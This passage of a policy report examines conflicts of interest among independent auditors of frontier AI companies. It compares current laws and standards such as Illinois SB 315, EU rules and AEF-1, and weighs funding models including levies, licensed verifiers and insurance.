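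The same reasoning applies in AI, since a former OpenAI engineer who audits Anthropic might favour OpenAI or still own its shares. But nearly all frontier AI companies compete with each other, so a ban that covered rivals would stop their recent employees from auditing almost any of them.

Suppose ten specialists can review a large training cluster, in line with the earlier rough estimate. Suppose six of them left AI companies in the past two years, two from each of three companies. The table shows how many could do the work under a two-year rule.

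| Rule for people who left within two years | At a company that two of them left: can work / can lead | At a company that none of them left: can work / can lead |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| May not audit their former employer | 8 / 8 | 10 / 10 |
| May not audit any frontier AI company | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 |
| May advise but not lead at their former employer | 10 / 8 | 10 / 10 |
| May advise but not lead at any frontier AI company | 10 / 4 | 10 / 4 |

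The programme estimated earlier would need about 14 cluster specialists, or three to four if each joined an assessment for only one month out of four. The four people left under the full ban could barely cover this lighter schedule. If one of them fell ill or took a job at an AI company, some audits would be delayed.

Barring a company's recent employees from leading its audits loses much less expertise than barring them from taking part, because the leader of an audit need not be a cluster specialist. An experienced accountant or security auditor could lead and rely on a recent employee for technical facts. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar compromise. But a leader who doesn't understand the cluster can't easily tell when the specialist has left something out. A second specialist from a different company could check the facts that matter most, which takes much less work than repeating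 the whole review.

A waiting period for people who move from the auditor to the company would reduce the hope of an immediate job, but researchers who expect to work at an AI company one day might then never join an evaluator. Someone who had assessed several companies would be barred from much of the industry for a time. METR, Anthropic and OpenAI are all based in California, where the law voids most contracts that stop people from taking another job, so an evaluator there probably couldn't enforce such a ban on its former staff.

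Congress avoided this difficulty in accounting by penalizing the audit firm, which loses the client. In AI, a company could abuse the same rule to get rid of a strict auditor by hiring one of its staff. A listed company that did this could turn to another large audit firm, but a frontier AI company might have no other competent evaluator available and might prefer to have none.

American law has a milder rule for credit ratings that would suit AI better. When an analyst leaves to work for a company they rated, the agency must review the analyst's work on that company from the previous year and correct the rating if the conflict affected it. An evaluator could do the same for its reports and publish the result. If each review took two people one month and four people a year left for companies they had assessed, the reviews would take eight person-months a year, about 1% of the 768 person-months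 that eight companies are estimated to need. The reviewers would need access to the old evidence, so the evaluator's agreement with the company would have to guarantee it.

### Recusal, shares and pay

When an evaluator's employee is discussing a job with a company, the natural remedy is recusal, or standing aside from decisions that relate to that company. Berkeley Lab's *Requirements and Policies Manual* explains that California law already forbids University of California employees to make, take part in or influence a government decision that directly relates to a prospective employer. An evaluator could adopt the same rule for its staff and require them to report any job approach from a company within a few days.

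Requiring evaluators to stand aside while they consider a job at the company they are auditing usually disrupts the assessment very little. If one member of a team of six stood aside for six weeks of a four-month assessment, the team would lose about 6% of its working time. The disruption is much greater if that person is the only one who understands the training cluster. A company could also weaken a team by offering a member a job halfway through, so the rule should apply only if the evaluator is interested in the job. Someone who refuses the offer at once and reports it could stay.

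Recusal helps less when an evaluator hopes to work for a company but has not yet discussed a job there. The credit analysts in Cornaggia and colleagues' study inflated ratings before they changed jobs, and an evaluator may want to impress a company for years before it contacts them. The best protection is probably to have people who don't want to leave, such as senior auditors late in their careers, sign off on conclusions.

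Selling shares removes a direct financial interest, but the rule in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) covers only shares in the company under evaluation. Shares in that company's rivals would give an evaluator a reason to be too harsh, so a better rule would cover every frontier AI company.

Former employees often hold private shares that they can sell only when the company arranges a sale, so a strict rule requiring them to sell might keep them out of auditing for months or years. A public listing, like the one Anthropic planned for November, makes selling easier, though employees usually have to wait some months afterwards. Selling can also mean missing out on later gains. If someone sold $1.5 million of shares, OpenAI's reported average stock award, and the price then doubled, they would miss a gain worth about three years of METR's highest advertised salary. American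 federal officials can defer the tax on a sale that ethics rules require, and extending that relief to auditors would lower the cost of selling without weakening the rule.

Some people instead promise to give their shares to charity. This removes most of the personal gain, but an evaluator who cares about the charity still benefits when the price rises. A blind trust does not work either if the owner knows it still holds the shares.

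Better pay for auditors would make company jobs less attractive without barring anyone from the work. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, on the model of larger, established industries. But better pay can't remove the attraction altogether while the companies offer shares that may multiply in value.

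Families and friendships are the hardest ties to regulate. A ban on assessing a spouse's employer is simple and would exclude few people, but a ban on assessing a friend's employer might exclude half of a small evaluator's staff, and nobody could define friendship precisely enough to enforce it. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public. The firm would not need to know anything about AI, so the review would not take up the time of scarce specialists. METR could also move out of the office it shares with AI company staff, though it would then have to pay rent and would lose some useful conversations.

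## What do present laws and standards demand of AI auditors?

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest frontier AI companies to hire an outside auditor every year, but each company will choose and pay its own auditor. The law does not restrict staff from moving between auditor and company, and no public body will inspect the auditor's work. European rules for large online platforms bar more ties between auditor and client, but they also let the client hire the auditor.

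The table below puts five questions to four sets of rules, with the American rules for auditors of listed companies added for comparison:

- The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known by its bill number, SB 315.
- The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.
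- Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software that employers use to screen job applicants.

| Rules | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Ties they bar | Staff who move | Who inspects the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The AI company | The company may pay, but not according to the result | A financial interest of either party in the other | No restriction, but the report must disclose conflicts | Nobody |
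| EU Code of Practice | The AI company | Not specified | Dependence on the company; company control over conclusions | No specific rule | Nobody, but the EU's AI Office can order its own evaluation |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | The platform | The platform, but not according to the result | Related consulting for a year before and after; more than ten years as auditor | No specific rule | Nobody routinely, but the European Commission can demand information |
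| New York City Local Law 144 | The employer or the software's seller | The employer or the seller | Involvement with the software; jobs or financial interests held during the audit | No rule on earlier or later jobs | Nobody |
| US listed companies | Independent directors | The company | Many kinds of consulting; financial interests | One-year wait when certain executives come from the auditor | PCAOB |

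### Illinois

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its audit rule applies to companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an auditor to report every year on whether it has done so. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, and the lead auditor must sign the report.

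The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfers "by internal or external parties". If a company wrote there that no single employee can copy a model, the auditor would have to check that claim. But the company could instead write that it limits access to staff who need it, which almost any set of permissions would satisfy. An earlier Illinois bill, HB 3506, would have required auditors to point out passages too vague to check, according to *AI Audits*, a 2025 memo comparing such laws. SB 315 does not require this.

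The Act's main independence rule bars a company from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. It doesn't define "financial interest", which accountants usually take to mean shares, loans and similar holdings. On that reading, Goodfire could not audit Anthropic while Anthropic still held the Goodfire shares it bought in 2025. Goodfire could audit OpenAI, because the Act doesn't cover a stake held by a rival of the audited company. Accenture could probably audit Anthropic despite their joint business group, since neither would own part of the other. But a court might read "financial interest" more broadly and count the profits Accenture expects from the joint business.

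The Act also requires auditors to work in line with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" is the name of a specific set of rules, which require auditors to be independent in fact and in appearance. If legislators meant those rules, the Act bars far more than shareholdings. But accountants wrote them for audits of financial statements, and the words "best practices" suggest that legislators used the phrase loosely. The meaning will remain unclear to companies and auditors until the state or a court settles it.

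An auditor must also have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. This lets an accounting firm qualify by hiring a specialist evaluator as a subcontractor, which would ease the shortage of experts. The Act allows a company to pay its auditor but does not require it to, so a nonprofit such as METR could do the work for free.

The Act has no cooling-off period, so an engineer could leave a company in December and audit it in January, or accept a job there the day after signing the audit report. The report must list everyone who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest, and the auditor's procedures for managing those conflicts. Outsiders can use the names to look up where people used to work, but the report won't show who was discussing a job with the company unless the auditor counts that as a conflict.

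Auditors have a right to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The Act gives them no express right to interview staff. It protects safety employees who report certain dangers or violations to the state, federal authorities or managers, but not those who report them to auditors. An employee who told the auditor about a shared administrator password would have to rely on other laws for protection. After the dismissals at OpenAI, many would probably keep quiet.

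Companies may also stop auditors from taking notes or from copying, keeping or removing documents. This restriction makes sense for documents describing where model weights are stored. But it could make the audit hard to check afterwards, because auditors might have little left except their report. American auditors of listed companies must keep their working papers for seven years, and PCAOB inspectors rely on those papers.

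Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings. HB 3506 would have let the state's attorney general read the unredacted version, but under SB 315 the attorney general receives the redacted copy and can request access only subject to redactions. The company must keep a full copy for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward, but the audit provisions don't require it to show that copy to anyone.

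The Act penalizes the company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. It sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report, though fraud law still applies. In the earlier worked example, honesty was the more profitable choice only if a dishonest auditor faced a penalty of about $61 million.

Illinois will charge each company a share of the cost of administering the Act. This gives the state a pool of money that no single company can withhold, but the money pays for officials, not auditors.

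### Other American laws

Legislators in New York and California considered similar audits and dropped them in 2025. According to *AI Audits*, a draft of New York's RAISE Act required a yearly outside audit, a review of internal controls and a certificate signed by the lead auditor, all of which are now in the Illinois Act. An early version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030. Dropping these requirements made the bills easier to pass and reduced the risk to trade secrets, but it left regulators relying mainly on what the companies write about themselves.

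Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the Illinois Act as the first American law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. SB 53 requires companies to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but a company can comply by disclosing that none did.

California enacted two laws on AI auditing in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. A 2025 draft of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. A 2025 draft of SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Either idea would fill a gap in the Illinois Act, which has no list of approved auditors and no procedure for removing a bad one.

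Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own if the federal law meets several conditions, including that it requires independent audits at least roughly as strict. A federal law that only required companies to publish their safety plans would therefore not qualify. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would have to meet the same conditions to replace the Illinois requirements.

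### The European Code and its exception

*AI Audits* explains that the EU's AI Act requires outside audits only for some high-risk uses of AI, where an approved body checks the maker's quality system. The Act does not require them for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Code of Practice asks developers to report the results of independent evaluations and independent security reviews, or to explain why there are none. By September 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the code, and xAI had signed its chapter on safety and security.

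The Code defines independence more broadly than Illinois does. Evaluators must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or in their management, and the developer must not control their conclusions. Operational dependence could include needing a company's cooperation to do the work, as nearly every evaluator of unreleased models does. If the EU read the Code that strictly, hardly any evaluators would qualify, so it will probably have to accept some dependence on developers for access.

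A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is similar to, and at least as safe as, a model already judged acceptable. It can also do so if it can't find a qualified independent evaluator despite looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

This second exception avoids the problem Europe had with medical devices, where the law demanded examiners who didn't exist. But the developer runs the search and judges who is qualified. A company that offered four weeks of access at short notice, while the few good evaluators were busy elsewhere, could honestly report that nobody had been available. The AI Office could reduce this risk by asking for the text of the call, the list of applicants and the reasons for rejecting each one. It has at least discussed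 evaluators' qualifications and independence at a workshop, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results.

The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Those experts would be the only evaluators in the table whom the company doesn't choose, apart from any that a government institute sends.

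### Europe's rules for platform audits

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act has the most detailed independence rules of the four. The platform pays for a yearly audit, but the fee can't depend on the findings. The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises, and must not try to influence the result. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after. The platform must change auditors after ten consecutive years with the same one.

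These rules would have barred the firm that helped Enron design the Raptors from auditing them the same year. If they applied to AI companies, they would also bar Goodfire from attesting to the safety of OpenAI training runs that it had just helped to repair. They would not cover Accenture's joint business with Anthropic if that business is unrelated to the matters under audit. They also do not cover an auditor's employee who hopes to work for the platform.

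When the European Commission investigates a platform, it can require auditors to hand over information and can fine them for misleading answers. It has no programme of regular inspections, so an auditor whose client the Commission never investigates may never have to explain its work.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised, among other things, to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices, NPR reported. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not specify who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both keep this promise with assessments of very different quality.

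Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and issued Anthropic's certificate for AI management in 2025, so stricter rules would probably bring it business. But she is right about the gap, because the accord's wording on auditors doesn't stop a firm from writing a favourable report on safety controls it helped design. The accord does call for an independent committee of the company's board to oversee findings and responses. An attentive committee could refuse to hire such a firm, but board committees can fail, as Enron's committee of outside directors did.

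### AEF-1 and its critics

The standard that comes closest to filling this gap is AEF-1, which evaluators wrote for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum published it in December 2025 as a standard and checklist for independent evaluations, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce, which is now working inside OpenAI, founded and chairs the forum. AEF-1 is voluntary, but an evaluator can publish a completed checklist with its report, as METR does.

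Under section 2.2 of AEF-1, the system provider (the company whose AI is being evaluated) must not have exercised organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose clearly any potential conflict of interest relevant to the evaluation. More specific questions follow. One covers shares, including any stake a competitor holds in the evaluator, and another covers whether anyone working on the evaluation simultaneously works for the company or a direct competitor.

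Section 2.2 therefore forbids one kind of tie, while section 2.4 only calls for evaluators to disclose the others to readers. An evaluator with several serious conflicts could comply with section 2.4 by listing them all.

Bak-Coleman argues that the questions miss most of the conflicts that matter. In his invented example, a man leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, who still works there, and starts an evaluator with money from their father's charity. He then evaluates the company while his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary, and he writes a favourable report. No question on the checklist would catch any of this. His specific objections are:

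- **Past and future jobs.** The employment question misses someone who left the company last month, has just finished consulting for it, or has an offer from it.
- **Control by a competitor.** Section 2.2 covers only the company under evaluation. OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic without breaching it.
- **Family, friends and colleagues.** The standard is too lenient about personal ties, such as a sister's shares.
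- **Future access.** The standard can't deal with an evaluator's hope that the company will invite it back.
- **Donors' holdings.** A donor can own part of an AI company without the evaluator having to disclose it.

The first objection is the strongest, because evaluators could easily disclose past ties, as scientific journals already ask authors to do. New York City's rules have the same gap, since they cover only jobs and investments held during the audit.

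The AI Evaluator Forum partly met the objection about competitors in its September 2026 letter, which asked that no frontier AI company, whether client or rival, own or govern an embedded evaluator. AEF-1 could adopt the same wording, but it still wouldn't cover minority stakes, and so might not cover Anthropic's investment in Goodfire. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

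Donors' holdings are harder to deal with. An evaluator can ask its largest donors whether they own shares in AI companies, but almost anyone with a pension owns a little of Google or Microsoft. A workable rule would need a threshold, such as a stake worth more than the donor's gift to the evaluator. No disclosure rule can remove the conflict of interest that comes from wanting future access, because every evaluator who hopes to return has it. Guaranteeing access for several years would help more.

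People involved in the forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first essay by pointing him to AEF-1, which he criticised in his second. The standard's defenders could reply that the general duty in section 2.4 covers every conflict on his list, whatever the checklist asks. METR did disclose that one of its evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic, though no question required it. But the checklist for METR's *Frontier Risk Report* left out a contributor's recent job at OpenAI. The specific questions matter more than the general duty, because people filling in forms tend to answer the questions in front of them.

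Bak-Coleman also thinks the forum ignored what other fields have learned. AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, while the conflict policy of the main association of medical editors is about one. AEF-1 is longer partly because it covers other subjects, and conflicts of interest take up only a few of its pages. Roughly a third of its 39 references are to the authors' own work, and nearly all concern AI. The lack of literature from other fields is a fairer criticism, because medicine has decades of experience with researchers who depend on drug companies.

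### How security certifiers police themselves

Security certification is older than AI auditing and has ways of checking its auditors. Only licensed accounting firms can issue SOC 2 reports, and they must follow the independence rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Every three years, another accounting firm reviews a sample of each firm's work, which must include SOC 2 work if the firm does any. The reviewers grade the firm pass, pass with deficiencies or fail. A firm that does badly must take corrective steps or risk losing its place in the peer review programme, which most states require for a licence.

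In peer review, the firm under review normally chooses and pays its reviewer, and may later review firms like the one that judged it. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen under this system in 2001. Congress replaced it with PCAOB inspections for auditors of listed companies, but peer review still covers SOC 2 work.

Under ISO 27001, a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, oversees the certifiers. It examines their procedures, watches some of their auditors at work, and can withdraw its approval. International rules forbid certifiers to certify a security system they advised the client on. An individual auditor who has advised a client should normally wait two years before auditing it.

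These rules address self-review better than anything written specifically for AI evaluators, but accreditation has weaknesses. Accreditation bodies depend largely on fees from the certifiers they approve. A company can also buy an ISO 27001 certificate from an unaccredited certifier, and a customer may not notice. In both schemes, the client picks the certifier and decides which of its computer systems the certificate covers.

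The accounting profession is now extending SOC 2 towards AI. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents, that combines a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of the agents. Quarterly tests suit products that change often. Customers may learn a good deal from them about whether a chatbot leaks data, but the tests would not show who inside a frontier AI company can copy its model weights.

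### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has required independent audits of AI for longer than any of these regimes. Since July 2023, employers there may use automated hiring software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The test compares how often the software selects or favourably scores people of different sexes and races. The auditor must not have helped to make, sell or use the software, and during the audit must not work for the employer or the seller or hold a financial interest in either. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish poor results and legally keep using the software.

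In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these summaries. They found 18 audit reports, under 5% of the sample, and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers only software that largely replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its software does that. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer uses no such software, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it.

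For a study published the same year, Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people working under the law. They found that the law did not define clearly enough which software it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so auditors, software vendors and employers settled these questions among themselves. Auditors also had trouble getting data from the vendors.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the city's enforcement in a report published in December 2025. The responsible city department had received two complaints in about two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software never reached the department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

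The second count may include some companies that were complying, since the auditors called the cases only potential breaches. Still, a gap that large suggests the first check wasn't very thorough. It also shows the weakness of relying on complaints to enforce a law, since job applicants rarely know what software rejected them. The public will know even less about who can copy an AI model. Illinois avoids part of New York's problem because its law applies based on computing power and revenue, which a company can't easily reinterpret.

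### The first platform audits in Europe

The first 19 platforms and search engines audited under the Digital Services Act began publishing their reports in late 2024. Ernst & Young audited the Google and Meta services, the consultancy FTI audited X, and Holistic AI, a specialist in AI governance, audited Wikipedia. Large professional firms did most of the audits, even though a new field might have given smaller auditors a chance to compete.

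Several platforms received an overall opinion of "negative", which may seem surprising given that they pay their auditors. One reason is that, under the Commission's detailed rules, a single failed duty makes the whole opinion negative, so auditors could report a minor failure without condemning the client's whole business. Auditors also knew that the Commission would be examining the same platforms, and an auditor who approves something that a regulator later punishes looks either careless or too willing to please the client. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly over the platform's archive of advertisements, which the yearly audits also cover.

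The reports were weaker on questions of judgement. Auditors can easily check whether a platform has a working complaints form, but it is much harder to say whether the platform has done enough to reduce a risk to public debate. They sometimes judged compliance with such duties by benchmarks and definitions that the platform had supplied. They gave no conclusion on some duties that the Commission was already investigating, so readers learned least about the most disputed questions. An Illinois auditor will have to judge a company against a framework that the company wrote, and the state has no team of specialists like the Commission's examining the same questions.

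## Who should choose and pay AI auditors instead?

A shared fund, a public body, an insurer or the government could choose and pay an AI company's auditor. Lawmakers have shown most interest in another idea, licensed private verifiers, but most versions still let the company choose and pay its verifier.

Some AI companies accept that the present arrangement should not last. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require developers to engage at least one qualified evaluator, and asks governments and industry to make sure evaluators have funding and access. In the meantime, Anthropic pays its own evaluator, Accenture, which was already running the largest deployment of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

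### A fund the companies share

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) is the most developed proposal for a voluntary pool. Each leading AI company would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into an AI Assessment Fund. At the time, the top companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million. That is similar to what a large American company pays its financial auditor.

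An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would decide who qualifies as an assessor, choose one for each job and pay the fee. The Frontier Model Forum could provide the initial money by expanding a smaller research fund it already supports. Having the nonprofit between the companies and the assessors would also reduce the antitrust risk of competitors buying a service together.

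Although a harsh report would not hurt the assessor's standing with the fund, the company could refuse access next time or leave the fund. Koivula and Tlaie want sanctions for companies that retaliate and a protected channel for assessors to report interference, but a voluntary fund can impose only the sanctions its members have agreed to. It could protect itself a little by collecting three years of contributions in advance and keeping them if a member left, so a company angry about one report would save no money by leaving.

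The formula also favours companies that rent their computing from cloud providers, because they have little capital spending of their own. Google would pay far more than a similarly capable rival that owned no data centres. Charging a share of revenue, or of all spending on computing, would be fairer.

The main advantage of a pooled fund is that the companies could start one without waiting for a law. Koivula and Tlaie published their plan for one in July 2025, but more than a year later no such fund existed.

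### A compulsory levy

A law could require every frontier AI company to pay a levy to a public body, which would assign each company an auditor from an approved list. Stein and colleagues describe a similar pool of firms, with a public body appointing each firm to the audits that suit its expertise. A company that received a bad report could not withhold the money or replace the auditor, and the public body could order it to fix the problems or pass the report to a regulator with the power to fine it. This system is the closest equivalent to the arrangement that cut false reports in Gujarat.

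A very small levy would be enough. Anthropic put its annual revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at over $47 billion in May 2026, and OpenAI put its own at over $20 billion for 2025. At a rate of 0.1%:

0.1% × ($47 billion + $20 billion) = $67 million a year

Both figures are minimums and both companies have grown since, so the same rate would probably raise more now. The table compares the result with the cost of evaluation and what evaluators currently receive.

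| Money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Levy of 0.1% on Anthropic and OpenAI | $67 million a year |
| Four assessments a year at eight companies, as estimated earlier | $38 million a year, or about $51 million allowing for holidays, training and gaps |
| Contributions to METR in 2024 | $13.6 million |
| Donors' commitments to METR in the six months to August 2026 | $71 million, possibly spread over several years |
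| Budget of the UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year |

The levy would therefore cover the whole estimated programme, with some left over to run the body that assigns the auditors. AI companies could easily afford it. Anthropic expects to put $1 billion or more into evaluation capacity over five years (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). That is an average of at least $200 million a year, more than four times the $47 million it would owe under the levy.

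The supply of auditors would be a tighter limit than the money. At $600,000 a person, $67 million would pay for about 110 people, more than half of the roughly 200 who do this work outside government. If the public body spent the money quickly, it would mostly bid up the salaries of people who already work as evaluators.

Anthropic would provide 70% of the $67 million, so if the levy were voluntary, it could deprive the system of most of its funding by leaving. Basing the charge on revenue also keeps it low for smaller developers. A company with revenue of $500 million, the threshold in the Illinois law, would owe $500,000, about the price of one audit at the lowest assurance level.

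Under public assignment, officials could send a lenient auditor to a company the government favours and a hostile one to a company it is quarrelling with. Choosing at random from the qualified auditors would make this harder, but it would not help much in a field this small. Only two auditors might remain once the assigning body had excluded everyone with a conflict of interest.

### Licensed verifiers that compete for clients

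In *Regulatory Markets*, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a market in regulation. The government would decide what outcomes it wants, such as an acceptable level of risk, and license private bodies to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these bodies, which would compete for their business. Supporters argue that legislators understand frontier AI less well than the people building it, and that rules written in advance will soon be out of date.

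Later proposals call such a body an independent verification organisation. The nonprofit Fathom has promoted a version in which a state authorises the verifiers and companies seek certification voluntarily. Scholl writes in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that a certified company would gain partial protection from liability. Scholl also points out that Hadfield and Clark gave the private regulator the power to impose meaningful penalties short of dropping the client, and that Fathom left this power out.

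Some states have begun to build such systems. Connecticut will run a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not shield it completely. One of California's two new laws sets standards for verifiers, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), and the governor asked experts to advise by November on whether to require AI companies to embed evaluators. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier.

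Under most of these schemes, the company chooses a verifier from the licensed list and pays it. If the verifier refuses a certificate, the company can correct the fault or try another verifier. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, calls this the key design flaw, since a verifier with high standards may lose work to one with lower standards. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind both of the state's new auditing laws, has also said that contracts between evaluators and the companies they check can create a conflict of interest.

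Scholl compares the verifiers to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and took their business elsewhere if an agency refused the top grade. The agencies had government recognition, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened their survival. Accountants have also faced light penalties. Scholl cites the $745,000 fine that accountants for FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, had to pay.

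Defenders reply that the government can revoke a verifier's licence. As with an auditor's reputation, the strength of this deterrent depends on how many clients the verifier has. A verifier with four equally profitable clients and no other income loses one client if it refuses a certificate, and all four if the government catches it issuing a false one. Honesty is therefore more profitable only if the chance of being caught is above 25%. With eight clients, the threshold falls to 12.5%. But the government would find it very hard to close down a single verifier for the whole industry, because no company could then get a certificate.

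Supporters of a compulsory federal system also point out that the government would define the standard. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* explains that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would decide what risk is acceptable, with help from the White House science office, security agencies and outside experts. This would stop a company from setting itself an easy target, but verifiers could still differ in how thoroughly they check. If the standard said that no single employee may copy a model, a strict verifier might trace every copy and test the emergency accounts, while a lenient one might test a dozen ordinary accounts and issue the same certificate.

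Fathom has partly accepted the criticism. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. It leaves open whether there should be one verifier or many, but concedes that a competitive market suits the voluntary part better. An AI company could reasonably buy a voluntary certificate from any verifier it liked, since its customers can ignore a certificate they distrust. For catastrophic risks, the licences could stay and a public body could assign the verifier, as in the second half of the levy.

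### Insurers

The AI Frontiers essay proposes compulsory liability insurance for developers, so that the insurer judging the risk has its own capital at stake. The developer would pay a premium, and the insurer would choose and pay the auditor. After a bad report, the insurer could raise the premium, demand repairs or refuse cover. It could also offer lower premiums to companies that meet safety standards, which *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) compares to car insurers rewarding careful drivers.

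The developer would still choose its insurer, and might look for one that asked few questions. But an insurer that sent a careless auditor would pay for the damage the auditor failed to prevent, whereas a careless verifier would lose only its reputation. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues consider insurers "natural principals" for auditors, although they do not recommend any payment model because there is so little evidence.

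This argument weakens as the possible damage grows, because every policy has a limit. Suppose thieves who stole a model could cause $100 billion of damage, the chance of this is 0.1% a year, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected payout is only $1 million. The insurer would have no financial reason to spend more than that each year on preventing the theft, while an audit at the highest assurance level would cost several million. The public would bear 99% of the expected loss and have no say in how thorough the audit was.

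Experience with cyber insurance is also discouraging. Researchers writing in Lawfare cite it to argue that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that encourage safety. A post from the Institute for Law & AI adds that insurers probably can't model many of the most serious risks accurately. The think tank CSIS is more hopeful about insurance, but in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* it reports that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify clients' security.

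Insurers may not want to cover AI risks. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. If a government required AI companies to carry insurance and no insurer would sell it, the government would have to halt the companies' work or waive the requirement.

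An insurer would also need experts on frontier AI to price the risk. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* is sympathetic to insurers but concedes that nobody yet has sophisticated models of the risks of frontier AI. Insurers would have to hire or consult the same few hundred people as everyone else. Some of those people already work in both auditing and insurance. Rajiv Dattani, the METR board member who once advised Transluce, also works at the AI Underwriting Company, according to the affiliations Brundage and colleagues list.

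Supporters of insurance have several answers:

- **Shared benefits.** A fireproof house also protects its neighbours, but its owner gets no reward for that. An insurer that covers the whole street does. The same logic, in another post on the Institute for Law & AI site, suggests that an insurer of several AI companies would pay for safety work that no single company would fund. The post's author works for an AI insurance company. The argument depends on one insurer, or a joint pool, covering most of the industry, which is conceivable with about eight companies.
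- **Catastrophe bonds.** Investors put money into a separate legal entity and receive regular payments from the developer, but lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster occurs. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could make such bonds a condition of a licence. In the example above, a $5 billion bond would raise the expected bill for insurer and investors from $1 million to $6 million a year, which might just pay for a thorough audit. But a quiet theft might never meet the bond's definition of a disaster.
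- **Government insurance.** Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory public scheme, in which developers of models above a certain computing threshold pay a fee for each training run. The government can charge for damage that no private policy would cover, and spend the money on risk modelling and safety research by independent experts. Trout recommends basing the fee on computing power. If nothing else counted, a company would pay the same whether its access controls were excellent or useless, so the fee would have to depend on audits as well.
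- **A federal backstop.** CSIS would combine licensed verifiers with something like the Price-Anderson Act, which governs claims from nuclear accidents in the United States. Each nuclear operator buys private cover up to a limit, and all operators share the cost of larger claims up to a second limit. If AI companies had to share one another's losses, each would have a reason to want its rivals properly audited.

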